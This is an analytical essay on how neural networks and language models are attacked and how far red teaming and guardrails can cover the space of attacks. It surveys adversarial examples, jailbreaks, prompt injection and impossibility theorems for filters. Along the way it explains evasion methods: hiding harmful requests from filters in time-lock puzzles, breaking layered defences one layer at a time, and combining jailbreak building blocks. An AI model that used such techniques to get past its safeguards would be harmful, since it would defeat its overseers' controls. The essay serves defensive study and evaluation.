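# How many ways there are to attack a neural network, and how far red teaming and guardrails can cover them

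## What an attack surface is and how its size can be counted

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Neural networks label photographs, steer cars and, as large language models, write text and operate other software. Like any software that takes input from strangers, they have an attack surface, which is all the inputs an attacker could use to make the system misbehave. The attack surface of a web form is a few text fields, and a programmer can write down the rules for a valid entry, whereas a neural network's is nearly anything that anyone can type, photograph or hide in a document, and nobody can list in advance which of those inputs will make it misbehave. Developers have testers attack the system before others do, and they put filters around it. People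 in the field disagree about how much of the surface this can cover, partly because they count different things.

### From input to output

A common input for image classifiers is a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high. The network receives it as 150,528 whole numbers from 0 to 255, which are the red, green and blue values of every pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products in many combinations and applies a simple function to each sum. The result is a new list of numbers, the layer's activations. The next layer does the same to that list, and so on to the last layer, which gives one score for each possible label. The network chooses the label with the highest score.

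An input's representation at a given layer is the list of activations it produces there. Two different inputs with the same representation form a collision, and two with almost the same representation form a near-collision. From that layer on, the network processes colliding inputs identically, however different they look to a person.

A small program splits a language model's input text into tokens, chunks of about four characters on average, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a list of numbers, the model's layers process the whole sequence together, and the last layer scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The system picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any web page or email included in the input are all processed as one sequence.

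### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that made a network assign that label to x + r while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The search succeeded on every image and every network they tried. They altered a set of photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, and AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness steps. Random noise is far less effective. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could barely read them, but its accuracy fell to zero under tailored changes about a sixteenth as large.

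The paper named these altered images adversarial examples. The term now covers any input built to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reduced the search to one calculation per image. The paper's reasoning starts with a single unit that computes a weighted sum of n input values. If every value shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. Each value moves by only ε, but the change in the sum grows with n, which is large for an image. The method follows from the same reasoning. It was tested on handwritten digits, with changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range, which still leave a digit readable. One simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A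 stronger network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. These networks are old, but the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates that the weakness persists.

Language models introduced a new kind of forbidden output, such as help with weapons, which developers train them to refuse to give. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give it anyway. *Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two reasons why this training fails. The first is that a model learns both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and an attacker can set one aim against the other. The second is that general training covers far more than safety training, so a model can understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

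*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) connected these failures to the older work on images. Its experiments used altered images as prompts to get harmful text from a language model that also accepts images. Attacks that use only text are harder to search for, because tokens can't be adjusted slightly the way pixels can, only replaced with other tokens. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) nevertheless automated the search and found strings that worked when added to the end of many different requests.

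The third kind of attack, prompt injection, comes from someone other than the user. The attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, turning the model against its user's wishes. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) was an early demonstration. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message with a hidden instruction, which makes the assistant show its user a malicious link. Databases had a similar problem, which programmers solved by marking input as data that the database must never execute. A language model has no place for such a mark. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the model only ever predicts the "next token", so it may never be possible to rule the attack out.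 The attack can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it acts through other software. In July 2026, Constantin's *AI agent security* counted four research teams that had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days.

The terminology is not settled. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the email case "indirect" prompt injection and reserves "direct" for users who override a developer's instructions themselves. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) treat jailbreaks and prompt injections as instances of the same problem that researchers had studied in image classifiers for a decade. They note, however, that an algorithm that needs little compute beats any human attacker against image classifiers, whereas skilled people still routinely outdid automated searches against language models as of October 2025.

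### Red teams, guardrails and known patterns

Red teaming means attacking a system, by hand or automatically, to find its failures before others do. Microsoft's red team had examined more than 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe starting with the damage an attacker might want to do, working back to the routes that could cause it, and trying those routes, using software to generate and score variations. The available routes depend on the whole product. One model that accepted text and pictures usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when they were inside a picture.

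A guardrail is a filter or classifier around a model that blocks inputs or outputs judged harmful. Some guardrails are little more than word lists. Sander Schulhoff, who ran HackAPrompt, a public contest that collected over 600,000 attack prompts, writes in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that most guardrails on sale are language models trained to classify text as harmful or harmless. Such a guardrail has its own attack surface, and NIST warns that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

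A test or defence is pattern-based if someone built it from a list or sample of known attacks. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, describes matching against keywords, intent or known harmful structures as a widely used guardrail technique. A word list is pattern-based, and so is a classifier trained on thousands of collected jailbreaks. The classifier may also stop new attacks that resemble its examples, but only experiments can determine how similar they must be.

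The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. This rate depends heavily on the attacker. A static test sends a fixed set of attacks, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on two defences that mark or repeat trusted text in the prompt to keep the model on its user's task. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of *possible* attacks that a test has tried or a defence would stop. Neither figure measures it, because that would require knowing what the possible attacks are.

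### Counting the inputs

Each of the 150,528 positions in the photograph holds one of 256 values, so there are 256^150,528 possible images. That is about 10^362,500, a one followed by some 362,500 zeros. For text, with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a prompt of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, there are 200,000^100,000 possible prompts, or about 10^530,000. Including all shorter prompts adds only one part in 200,000 to this total. For prompts of a million tokens, the exponent passes five million.

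Schulhoff gives a larger figure for a model like GPT-5, a one followed by a million zeros. That is roughly the number of possible prompts of 189,000 tokens with a 200,000-token vocabulary. He compares it with the number of atoms in the universe, about 10^80, and points out that nobody could test that many prompts. At the rate he assumes, a thousand prompts a second, a tester who started at the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^20 by now.

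The arithmetic is right, but Schulhoff describes the figure as the number of "potential prompts, and thus attacks", and not every prompt is an attack. The figure counts every possible string of tokens, including every harmless question, and nearly all of these strings are gibberish. A program that answered "no" to everything would accept the same 10^1,000,000 prompts, and no jailbreak would work on it. One reader objected under the essay that the number applies equally to con artists, who also have endless things they could say to a victim. The number cannot show that a particular system is weak, though Schulhoff also makes other arguments against guardrails.

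### Inputs, successes, share and cost

People arguing about coverage often conflate four quantities that can vary independently: the number of possible inputs, the number that succeed as attacks, the share of all inputs that succeed, and the effort needed to find a successful one.

If any attack succeeds, many do. Vassilev shows that if prompts can be any length, a policy has infinitely many to forbid, because anyone can make a new one by putting a harmless sentence in front of the longest prompt on the list. The same method turns one working jailbreak into many, provided that the added text does not stop it from working. A count of successful attacks may therefore mean little, since most of them are variations of one attack.

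*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which researchers at three universities ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working injections and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection separately, then tested both versions with attacks they had not met before. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the version trained on the smaller one. The test was small and used tasks already known to be weak spots, but the larger collection gave weaker protection in three of four set-ups. The researchers attribute the gap at least partly to repetition, because a tool that finds one working trick keeps rewording it.

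Someone also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. In June 2026 the White House had a report on a jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request, told The Atlantic that the model had declined to review flawed code for security problems and then agreed to fix it (quoted in Willison, 2026). She described this as the model "working as intended", so by her standard the episode included no successful attacks.

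Successful attacks can be a tiny share of all possible prompts and still be huge in number. Suppose a jailbreak keeps working when the attacker replaces any or all of 200 words with a synonym. It then has 2^200 variants, or about 10^60, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. These variants are still too small a fraction of the 10^530,000 possible prompts to ever turn up by chance, but that shouldn't reassure a defender, because attackers don't type at random.

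The effort an attack takes depends on how well the attacker can search, and the size of the space is almost no guide to it. A 128-bit encryption key has only about 10^38 possible values, far fewer than the number of possible prompts, yet finding the right one is infeasible because a wrong key gives no hint of where it lies. A neural network's scores shift a little with each change to the input, and a search can follow those shifts. Nasr and colleagues report that one well-known automated attack on language models uses 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to find a string of 20 tokens. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, there are about 10^106 such strings. They add that a defence should not count as secure in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Reuse reduces the effort further. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful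 requests in a domain (each study sets its own threshold), so an attacker has to find it only once. An attack that transfers, meaning that it succeeds against a model other than the one it was made for, can be developed on a cheaper model.

A filter that stops every attack on a long list therefore removes a great many successful attacks, but if rewording is easy, finding another may take no more effort than before. Another defence might leave countless successful attacks but make each of them very hard to find. The three main views of red teaming and guardrails differ on which of these changes matters. Schulhoff and Vassilev, for somewhat different reasons, hold that no set of tests or filters can cover the space, so a good score on known attacks is poor evidence of safety. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that no system is unbreakable and aim instead to push the cost of an attack above what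 the attacker would gain. Others want to repair the model itself or limit what it can do when it fails; NIST points to designs that assume a model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. The disagreement depends on whether unlike inputs really end up with the same representation, how much of the input space is adversarial, and whether an attack on one model works on the next. It also depends on whether defences built from known attacks stop new ones, what a red team's sample reveals about attacks it never tried, and how much time and money it now takes to break the best-protected models.

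## The view that no set of tests or filters can cover the space

Schulhoff argues for this view from experience. Others have tried to prove it mathematically, and their proofs establish very different amounts.

### The practical argument

Schulhoff starts with an example, which he calls somewhat speculative, of how companies buy AI security. A vendor tests the customer's system with an automated red-teaming tool, usually a language model that writes and improves attack prompts. The results are alarming, and the vendor then sells the customer a guardrail that supposedly catches almost all such attacks.

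He objects that the tool always finds a flaw. All the leading language models share one basic design, the transformer, and none of them resists every attack. By his count there are more than 2,000 automated red-teaming systems, and nearly all of them work against any model or defence. If every system fails a test, a buyer can't use the test to learn which system is safer, unless the test also records how long each one held out. But the fact that no model is perfect doesn't imply that the tools will always succeed, because a model could have flaws that no existing tool can reach. The claim that the tools always succeed is based on the systems people have attacked so far, and somebody has to check it again for each new generation.

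He objects to the guardrail because of the attacks it misses. If the number of possible attacks has a million zeros, a filter that stops 99% of them would still leave more than anyone could test. The argument works better without that number. Suppose a guardrail stops 99 in 100 attacks and an attacker's tries are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. After 500 tries, it is over 99%. An attacker who learns from each refusal should need fewer tries.

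The advertised 99% is also likely to be too high. Vendors usually measure it with a fixed set of prompts written to attack other models, whereas adaptive attacks broke every defence that Schulhoff and his co-authors tried. He adds that guardrails in live contests slowed people down but didn't make them give up. However, contestants are there to break the systems and may be more persistent than a criminal who has easier targets.

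Schulhoff's last point is that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". A fault in ordinary software usually sits in particular lines of code. Correcting those lines changes the outcome for every input that reaches them, and a programmer can often confirm that the fault has gone. No line in a language model corresponds to a jailbreak. The developer can train the model on the attack, which shifts many weights slightly, and the model then refuses that prompt and an unknown range of similar ones. Schulhoff says, rhetorically, that he would be 99.99% sure that a software fix had worked and just as sure that a model fix had not. He gives the example of a prompt injection that someone reported in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Perplexity said it had fixed the problem, but the attack still worked, and the same thing happened after a second report.

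He concedes that he finds refusals about weapons harder to break than agents, because it is easier to teach a model never to discuss bombs than to teach it when to send an email. He also sees some use in guardrails against one very specific behaviour, such as talking about a competitor. Both concessions suggest that coverage depends on how precisely a developer can define what the system must not do, and the mathematics depends on much the same condition.

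### A theorem after Gödel

Only a proof could show that defences must always fail, since experience covers only past failures. In June 2026 NIST announced one by Vassilev, a senior scientist there. He had posted a preprint in December 2025 and published the paper in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. In his words, there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Trade press articles, such as Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, repeated the claim without examining the proof.

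The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Roughly, if a set of axioms is consistent, covers ordinary arithmetic, and could be listed by a program, then some true statements can't be proved from it. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the length of computer programs.

He begins with a policy, which sorts all possible prompts into those the system should process and those it should block. A checker is a program C(T, p) that takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 if T is true and p proves it. The paper treats guardrails as checkers, and its first example of a statement is that the policy forbids a certain prompt x.

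Vassilev then picks a number n and changes the statement T to "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", measured in bits. A very short program can output a million repetitions of "ab", but a long string without any pattern needs a program about as long as itself. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because harmless padding can always make one longer, so T must be true of some of them.

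Suppose a search program goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, in order of length. When the checker accepts a proof of T for some prompt x, the program outputs x and stops. Its text is fixed except for the number n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is one million, which takes 20 bits to write, the whole program is 10,020 bits long. If it ever output a prompt, it would have found a proof that no program of a million bits or fewer can produce that prompt, and then produced it with only 10,020 bits. The search therefore never succeeds. T is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, but the checker can't verify it for any of them.

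From this Vassilev concludes that there are adversarial prompts that "will evade any policy".

### From the theorem to the headline

That conclusion doesn't follow. The checker fails to verify how long a program must be to output a certain prompt, but a guardrail doesn't need that information. It only has to recognise that the prompt is forbidden, and the proof doesn't identify any forbidden prompt that a guardrail would miss. By the paper's definition, the prompts in question all belong to the set that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks".

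A filter can catch every forbidden prompt even when the theorem applies to the policy. Suppose a company forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, and for infinitely many of them no checker can verify the statement about program length, but a word search a few lines long catches them all. The policy is bad, because it blocks history students and misses anyone who avoids the word, but the theorem applies to it in full. The example also undermines the paper's more general argument that a finite set of rules can't keep up with an unlimited number of prompts, because a single rule can cover infinitely many.

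The paper's search program also raises a problem, because it goes through every forbidden prompt up to a certain length before moving on to longer ones. To do that, it must contain a procedure that separates forbidden prompts from allowed ones, which would be a perfect filter. The proof therefore assumes that a perfect filter exists, which the paper's headline rules out. A repaired proof could use a program that lists forbidden prompts one by one without ever completing the list, but the unprovable statement would still be about program length.

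A guardrail that refuses every prompt is another counterexample. It is useless, but it is a finite set of rules that no attack gets past. Any proof that filters must fail therefore has to use the requirement that harmless prompts get through. Vassilev includes this requirement in his definition of alignment but never uses it in his proof.

Real models accept prompts only up to some maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and the paper gives a separate theorem for this case. A prompt of 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes about 1.8 million bits to write down. If n is one million, there may be forbidden prompts that no program of that length can output, and the earlier argument still works. If n is two million, a program can simply contain the prompt and print it, so the programs within the limit can together output every forbidden prompt. The paper calls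 this "full coverage", which is unrelated to the share of attacks that a guardrail stops. T is then false of every forbidden prompt, and the checker correctly accepts no proof of it. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied, but the theorem is supposed to supply a *true* statement that the checker can't verify.

Vassilev also makes a better argument that doesn't rely on Gödel. The request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. A filter must either block the historian and the student or risk helping the thief. More computing power doesn't help if the text lacks the information needed to tell them apart. This limits any filter that sees only the text, but only for requests that have a legitimate reading.

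His practical advice, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is also milder than the headline. He notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a working prompt, and that each new rule may stop attacks that worked before. He recommends constant searching and updating to make attacks require more resources than attackers have.

### When a perfect filter exists

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) defined a policy as a set of forbidden model outputs and a guard as a program that passes or blocks each output. A guard is sound if it blocks everything forbidden, permissive if it passes everything allowed, and exact if it does both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a guard can block everything. They proved that, for a model able to produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some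 algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a given string is forbidden.

A guard can enforce a policy exactly only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks it. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on code that would do harm when run. If someone adds a harmful action to the end of a harmless program, the new program does harm only if the original finishes. A perfect guard could therefore determine whether any program will finish, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. Under such a ban, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many allowed outputs.

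This conclusion does concern telling forbidden outputs from allowed ones, and it relies on the requirement that allowed outputs pass. It also fits Schulhoff's concessions, since a developer can exactly enforce a rule about wording but often can't do the same for a rule about meaning or effect.

Amer and colleagues state a large exception to their theorem. If outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and an exact guard always exists. In principle, it could be a table with a verdict for every possible output. Every deployed chatbot has such a limit, so a perfect filter exists for each one. Knowing only that the filter exists is of no practical use to a defender, just as knowing only that an attack exists is of no practical use to an attacker. Nobody could fill in or store the table, and no general procedure turns a length limit into a guard for an undecidable policy.

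Another recent theorem concerns wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrapper can't make every prompt safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. The paper gives every prompt a danger score and calls it safe if the score is below a threshold. Along a smooth path from a safe prompt to a dangerous one, the wrapper changes nothing until the score reaches the threshold. Because its output can't jump suddenly, it also leaves the prompt exactly at the threshold unchanged, and that prompt isn't safe.

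The proof is correct, and a computer has checked it, but it guarantees only a borderline failure. To show that clearly dangerous prompts get through, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that the danger rises faster in some direction than the wrapper can reduce it. A filter that rejects prompts outright makes the kind of jump that the theorem excludes, and they say their result doesn't cover such filters. Most guardrails on sale work this way, so the theorem has little bearing on them.

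### Filters weaker than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a limit that does apply to filters that reject. They presented a revised version at a 2026 conference under the more modest title *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. The filter in their proof sees the prompt but not the model's weights. It must let innocent prompts through with high probability, so it cannot refuse everything.

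The filter must also be much cheaper to run than the model. Developers have good reason to build filters this way, because checking every prompt adds delay and cost. Ball and colleagues give the example of Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta with about 12 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have. Someone would have to make sure that a filter as capable as the model was trustworthy, and if it was, the developer could use it in place of the model.

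The proof exploits this difference in computing power with a time-lock puzzle, an idea that cryptographers published in 1996. The puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of work. One version starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a large number n, and repeats this t times. Each squaring uses the result of the one before, so adding more computers doesn't help. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they know the two prime numbers whose product is n. Everyone else needs about t steps to open the puzzle. Nobody has proved that they have no faster method, but cryptographers consider that a reasonable assumption.

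Ball and colleagues show how to hide a harmful request from a filter. They start with a program that writes innocent prompts, using random digits to choose the wording, and replace those digits with a puzzle that contains the request. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the puzzle from random digits, or the resulting prompts from innocent ones. If it lets innocent prompts through, it lets these through as well. The model does have enough time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request.

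Commercial filters are smaller than the models they protect, but that isn't enough to show that the theorem applies to them, because the theorem also depends on how much weaker the filter is. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the model a running time of t and the filter a running time of t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, a model that took a trillion steps would be paired with a filter that took a million. A filter that took a tenth as many steps as its model would then be far too strong for the theorem to apply, but the theorem would cover it if ε were close to 1.

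The theorem's other limitation is that it proves only that *some* model exists for which filtering fails. Ball and colleagues design that model to search its prompts for puzzles and follow whatever instructions it finds inside them. They admit that it behaves in a "contrived and deliberately pathological manner". They argue that an outside party who imposes a filter without seeing the model's weights needs one that works for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. They also point out that seemingly artificial flaws have turned out to matter in computer security. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a weakness that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case.

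Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that a follow-up study, inspired by the theorem, obtained forbidden answers from several of that year's commercial models. This is the best answer to the objection that the theorem is contrived, since nobody had designed those models to fail. But the study doesn't support the magazine's statement that the results should hold for "any filter-based alignment system", because the theorem on prompts doesn't cover filters about as powerful as their models.

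Ball and colleagues also tested two small filters from 2024 on 1,097 published jailbreaks. About 34% got past one filter and 79% got past the other. These results are weak evidence for the theory they use them to support. Catching published jailbreaks is much easier than opening a time-lock puzzle, and a better filter of the same size might catch the ones these missed.

A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answer as well as the prompt. It is stronger in one respect, because it holds even when the filter uses more computing power than the model. The proof hides harmful content in the answer, inside a puzzle that would take any practical filter too long to solve, and counts the answer as harmful if the hidden content is. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They have in mind cases such as a complex business plan that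 subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client, where the harm may become clear only after someone carries out the plan. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a chatbot that prints plain instructions for a weapon, because a competent reader could recognise the harm.

They conclude that safe filtering needs access to the model's internals and about as much computing power as the model itself. The theorems support this as a warning about the worst case, but they don't show that a filter with those resources would succeed, or that one that uses less computing power fails on the models people use.

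### Existence, share and cost

Suppose exactly one of the 10^530,000 possible prompts defeats a system, and the system's answers to all the others give no hint of which one it is. This system is safe for every practical purpose. A theorem that proves only that an attack exists doesn't distinguish it from a system that complies with every second harmful request.

A guard that makes infinitely many errors can still have a low error rate. Amer and colleagues show that, for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything allowed. This is possible because nearly all the outputs people ever receive come from some finite, possibly huge, set. The guard passes the allowed members of that set and blocks everything else. It wrongly blocks infinitely many possible outputs, but these mistakes can affect fewer than one in a billion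 of the outputs produced in use.

An average like this offers little protection against someone who looks for the exceptions, and here the mathematics supports Schulhoff's view. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output through, and λ is the least damage such an output does. If one use in 10,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $50 per use, however well the guard performs for everybody else. But the theorem doesn't give a value for σ, which has to be measured by experiment.

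Some limit results do indicate how much effort an attack takes. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf, Wies and colleagues treated a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Training can make the bad part very unlikely to appear, but a prompt that resembles its output makes it more likely again. They proved that if the two parts produce different enough text, a long enough prompt can bring out the bad behaviour, however small its initial probability. Suppose, for example, that the odds of the bad part appearing start at one to a million and each sentence of the prompt doubles them. Twenty sentences bring the odds to about even, and thirty bring them to about a thousand to one. Such an attack would take little effort, and making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer would add only about ten sentences to the prompt. The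 result depends on treating the model as such a mixture, and on training that suppresses the bad part without removing it. It also applies to a model without a guardrail.

The construction by Ball and colleagues goes furthest, because it completely separates how rare a harmful prompt is from how hard it is to make. The program that writes innocent prompts almost never produces one that triggers the harmful behaviour, so a red team that drew its tests from that program could run them for years and find nothing. An attacker who knows the trick can make a working prompt about as quickly as the program makes an innocent one. A clean test record would therefore be worthless as evidence that the model is safe. Only measurement can show whether real models have weaknesses that are as rare in ordinary use and as easy for an attacker to reach. Amer and colleagues propose that rules for these systems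 replace "never" with a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary, when what they forbid is defined by its meaning or effect.

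## The view that the price of an attack matters, not the share covered

Some researchers and developers want to judge AI models as ciphers are judged, by how much effort it takes to find an attack that works. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine that tested a billion billion of them a second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find the one that opens a given message. Unless the cipher has a flaw that allows a shortcut, its users can accept that a successful attack exists and that nobody has tried more than a tiny share of the keys.

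Vassilev holds this view, despite his theorem. He told NIST that he wants to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", which he calls a "new economic equilibrium". He compares it to zero-day exploits, which attack ordinary software through flaws its maker doesn't know about and have often taken a government's resources to find and use. He recommends constant searching and updating, but he expects some attacks to succeed anyway, so he also wants operators to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly.

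Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that prompt injection will be contained as the buffer overflow was. Programmers never eliminated this memory fault, which was common in early-2000s software, but layers of defence and safer design now largely contain it. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, starts from the premise that "every frontier AI model has a price to break". In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported that this price differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models. Large developers take a similar approach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), for example, describes "defense in depth", which means layering several safeguards.

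### Many variants of a few mechanisms

Only one key decrypts an encrypted message, but many prompts may defeat a model. If these prompts were all unrelated, developers would have to find and block them one at a time, and attackers could always find another with little effort. Attacks can become harder only if one defence stops many of them at once.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) give some reason to think that one defence can stop many attacks in *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's full technical report. They assembled 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources: 23 ways of presenting a harmful request, 21 additions such as a false claim of authority, 17 ways of transforming the text, and 6 fixed follow-up messages. Combining these freely, with at most one transformation and one follow-up per attack, would give about six billion attacks. Many combinations make no sense, but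 more than 100 million remain. If these are spread evenly over the 23 ways of presenting a request, a defence that made one of those ways useless would stop over four million attacks.

A filter on the model's answers may not need to recognise the attack, because detailed instructions for making a weapon look much the same whichever prompt produced them.

Timm and colleagues rewrote the public prompts because they expected developers to have patched the exact wording of well-known ones. They write that "what transfers is the underlying mechanism", which supports the idea that mechanisms matter more than individual prompts but also implies that many patches block only specific wording. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, yielded no universal jailbreak in a sample of 1,500 combinations. Nobody could have patched 100 million variants separately, so the models' defences must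 respond to something the variants share.

Nobody knows how many mechanisms lie outside the 67. An expert's combinations worked best on the same models and subject areas as random combinations did, which Timm and colleagues take as a sign that the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more effectively. But both sets came from the same building blocks, so their agreement is little evidence about attacks made from anything else. A repair may also block a mechanism in only some subjects. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-made universal jailbreaks fell from ten to zero in biology but stayed level or rose in the other four areas, apparently because the developer had protected biology without disabling the mechanisms themselves.

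### Why defenders aim at universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains which attacks the company aimed to make harder. Anthropic was mainly concerned about people without expert training who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it expected them to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A universal jailbreak that leaves the quality of the answers intact could help such a person throughout the project, while a prompt that works once would be of little use. Anthropic therefore said that its safeguards "do not aim" to stop other jailbreaks, or to keep the model from giving single well-known facts such as the chemical formula of sarin.

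In a public contest against an earlier version of Anthropic's filters, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight questions, but only four got answers to all eight. Even those who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours to get the last one. At that rate, a project with thirty questions would take more than two working weeks.

How much a jailbreak matters also depends on what the attacker could do without it. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for scoring hacking-related jailbreaks on how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily attackers can turn them into a working attack, and how easily attackers can obtain them. A zero on the first score ends the assessment. For example, Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before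 then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

This reasoning depends on a guess about what attackers need. Anthropic admitted in 2025 that its protection was weaker when attackers need only a little guidance, and that it was unsure how likely such cases were. Its scale for grading hacking jailbreaks lets assessors raise the grade of a narrow jailbreak if a single output is dangerous enough, such as one that reveals an unknown flaw in common software. The reasoning also fits prompt injection poorly, because a hidden instruction can do its damage by working once, for example by making an agent send a payment.

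A reassuring finding from 2025 has also weakened. On seven of the eight contest questions, jailbroken answers contained less useful detail on average than those of a model without restrictions, although contestants may have stopped once they passed. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, cited newer Anthropic research in which this loss of detail had almost disappeared, and advised developers not to rely on it.

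### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a system has three filters, each of which misses 10% of attacks, and any one of them can block a request. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001), so an attacker who picks attacks at random needs about 1,000 tries.

However, filters often miss the same attacks, for instance because developers trained them on similar examples. If an attack that beats the first filter has a 50% chance of beating each later one, 2.5% of attacks get through (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025) and the attacker needs about 40 tries. Adding a fourth filter of the same kind would then only double the number of tries, whereas it would multiply it by ten if the filters failed independently.

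Attackers can break layered defenses more easily if they can work on one layer at a time. A combination lock with three dials has 1,000 settings, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, 30 tries are enough. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, from FAR.AI, reported that layered filters that had stopped ordinary attacks failed against an attack that targeted each layer in turn.

Developers therefore gain most from layers that fail for different reasons. Probes, which are small detectors that read a model's activations, take little compute to run, but Gleave warns that several defences that depend on the same activations can fail together. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) also lists measures that aren't filters, including access controls and the removal of dangerous material from training data. If the model never learned that material, a prompt that fools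 a classifier still can't retrieve it.

Some designs described as layered don't multiply protection. Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe that takes little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. An attack gets through if the probe misses it, or if the probe catches it and the classifier then clears it. If each stage missed 10% of attacks, the two together would miss 10% + 90% × 10% = 19%, more than either alone. The developer can make the probe very sensitive, because a false alarm only triggers a second check. If the probe missed 1%, the total would be 10.9%. The design mainly saves the defender money. It adds about 1% to the computing bill, whereas *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports 23% for an earlier system, and a developer can spend the savings on a better classifier.

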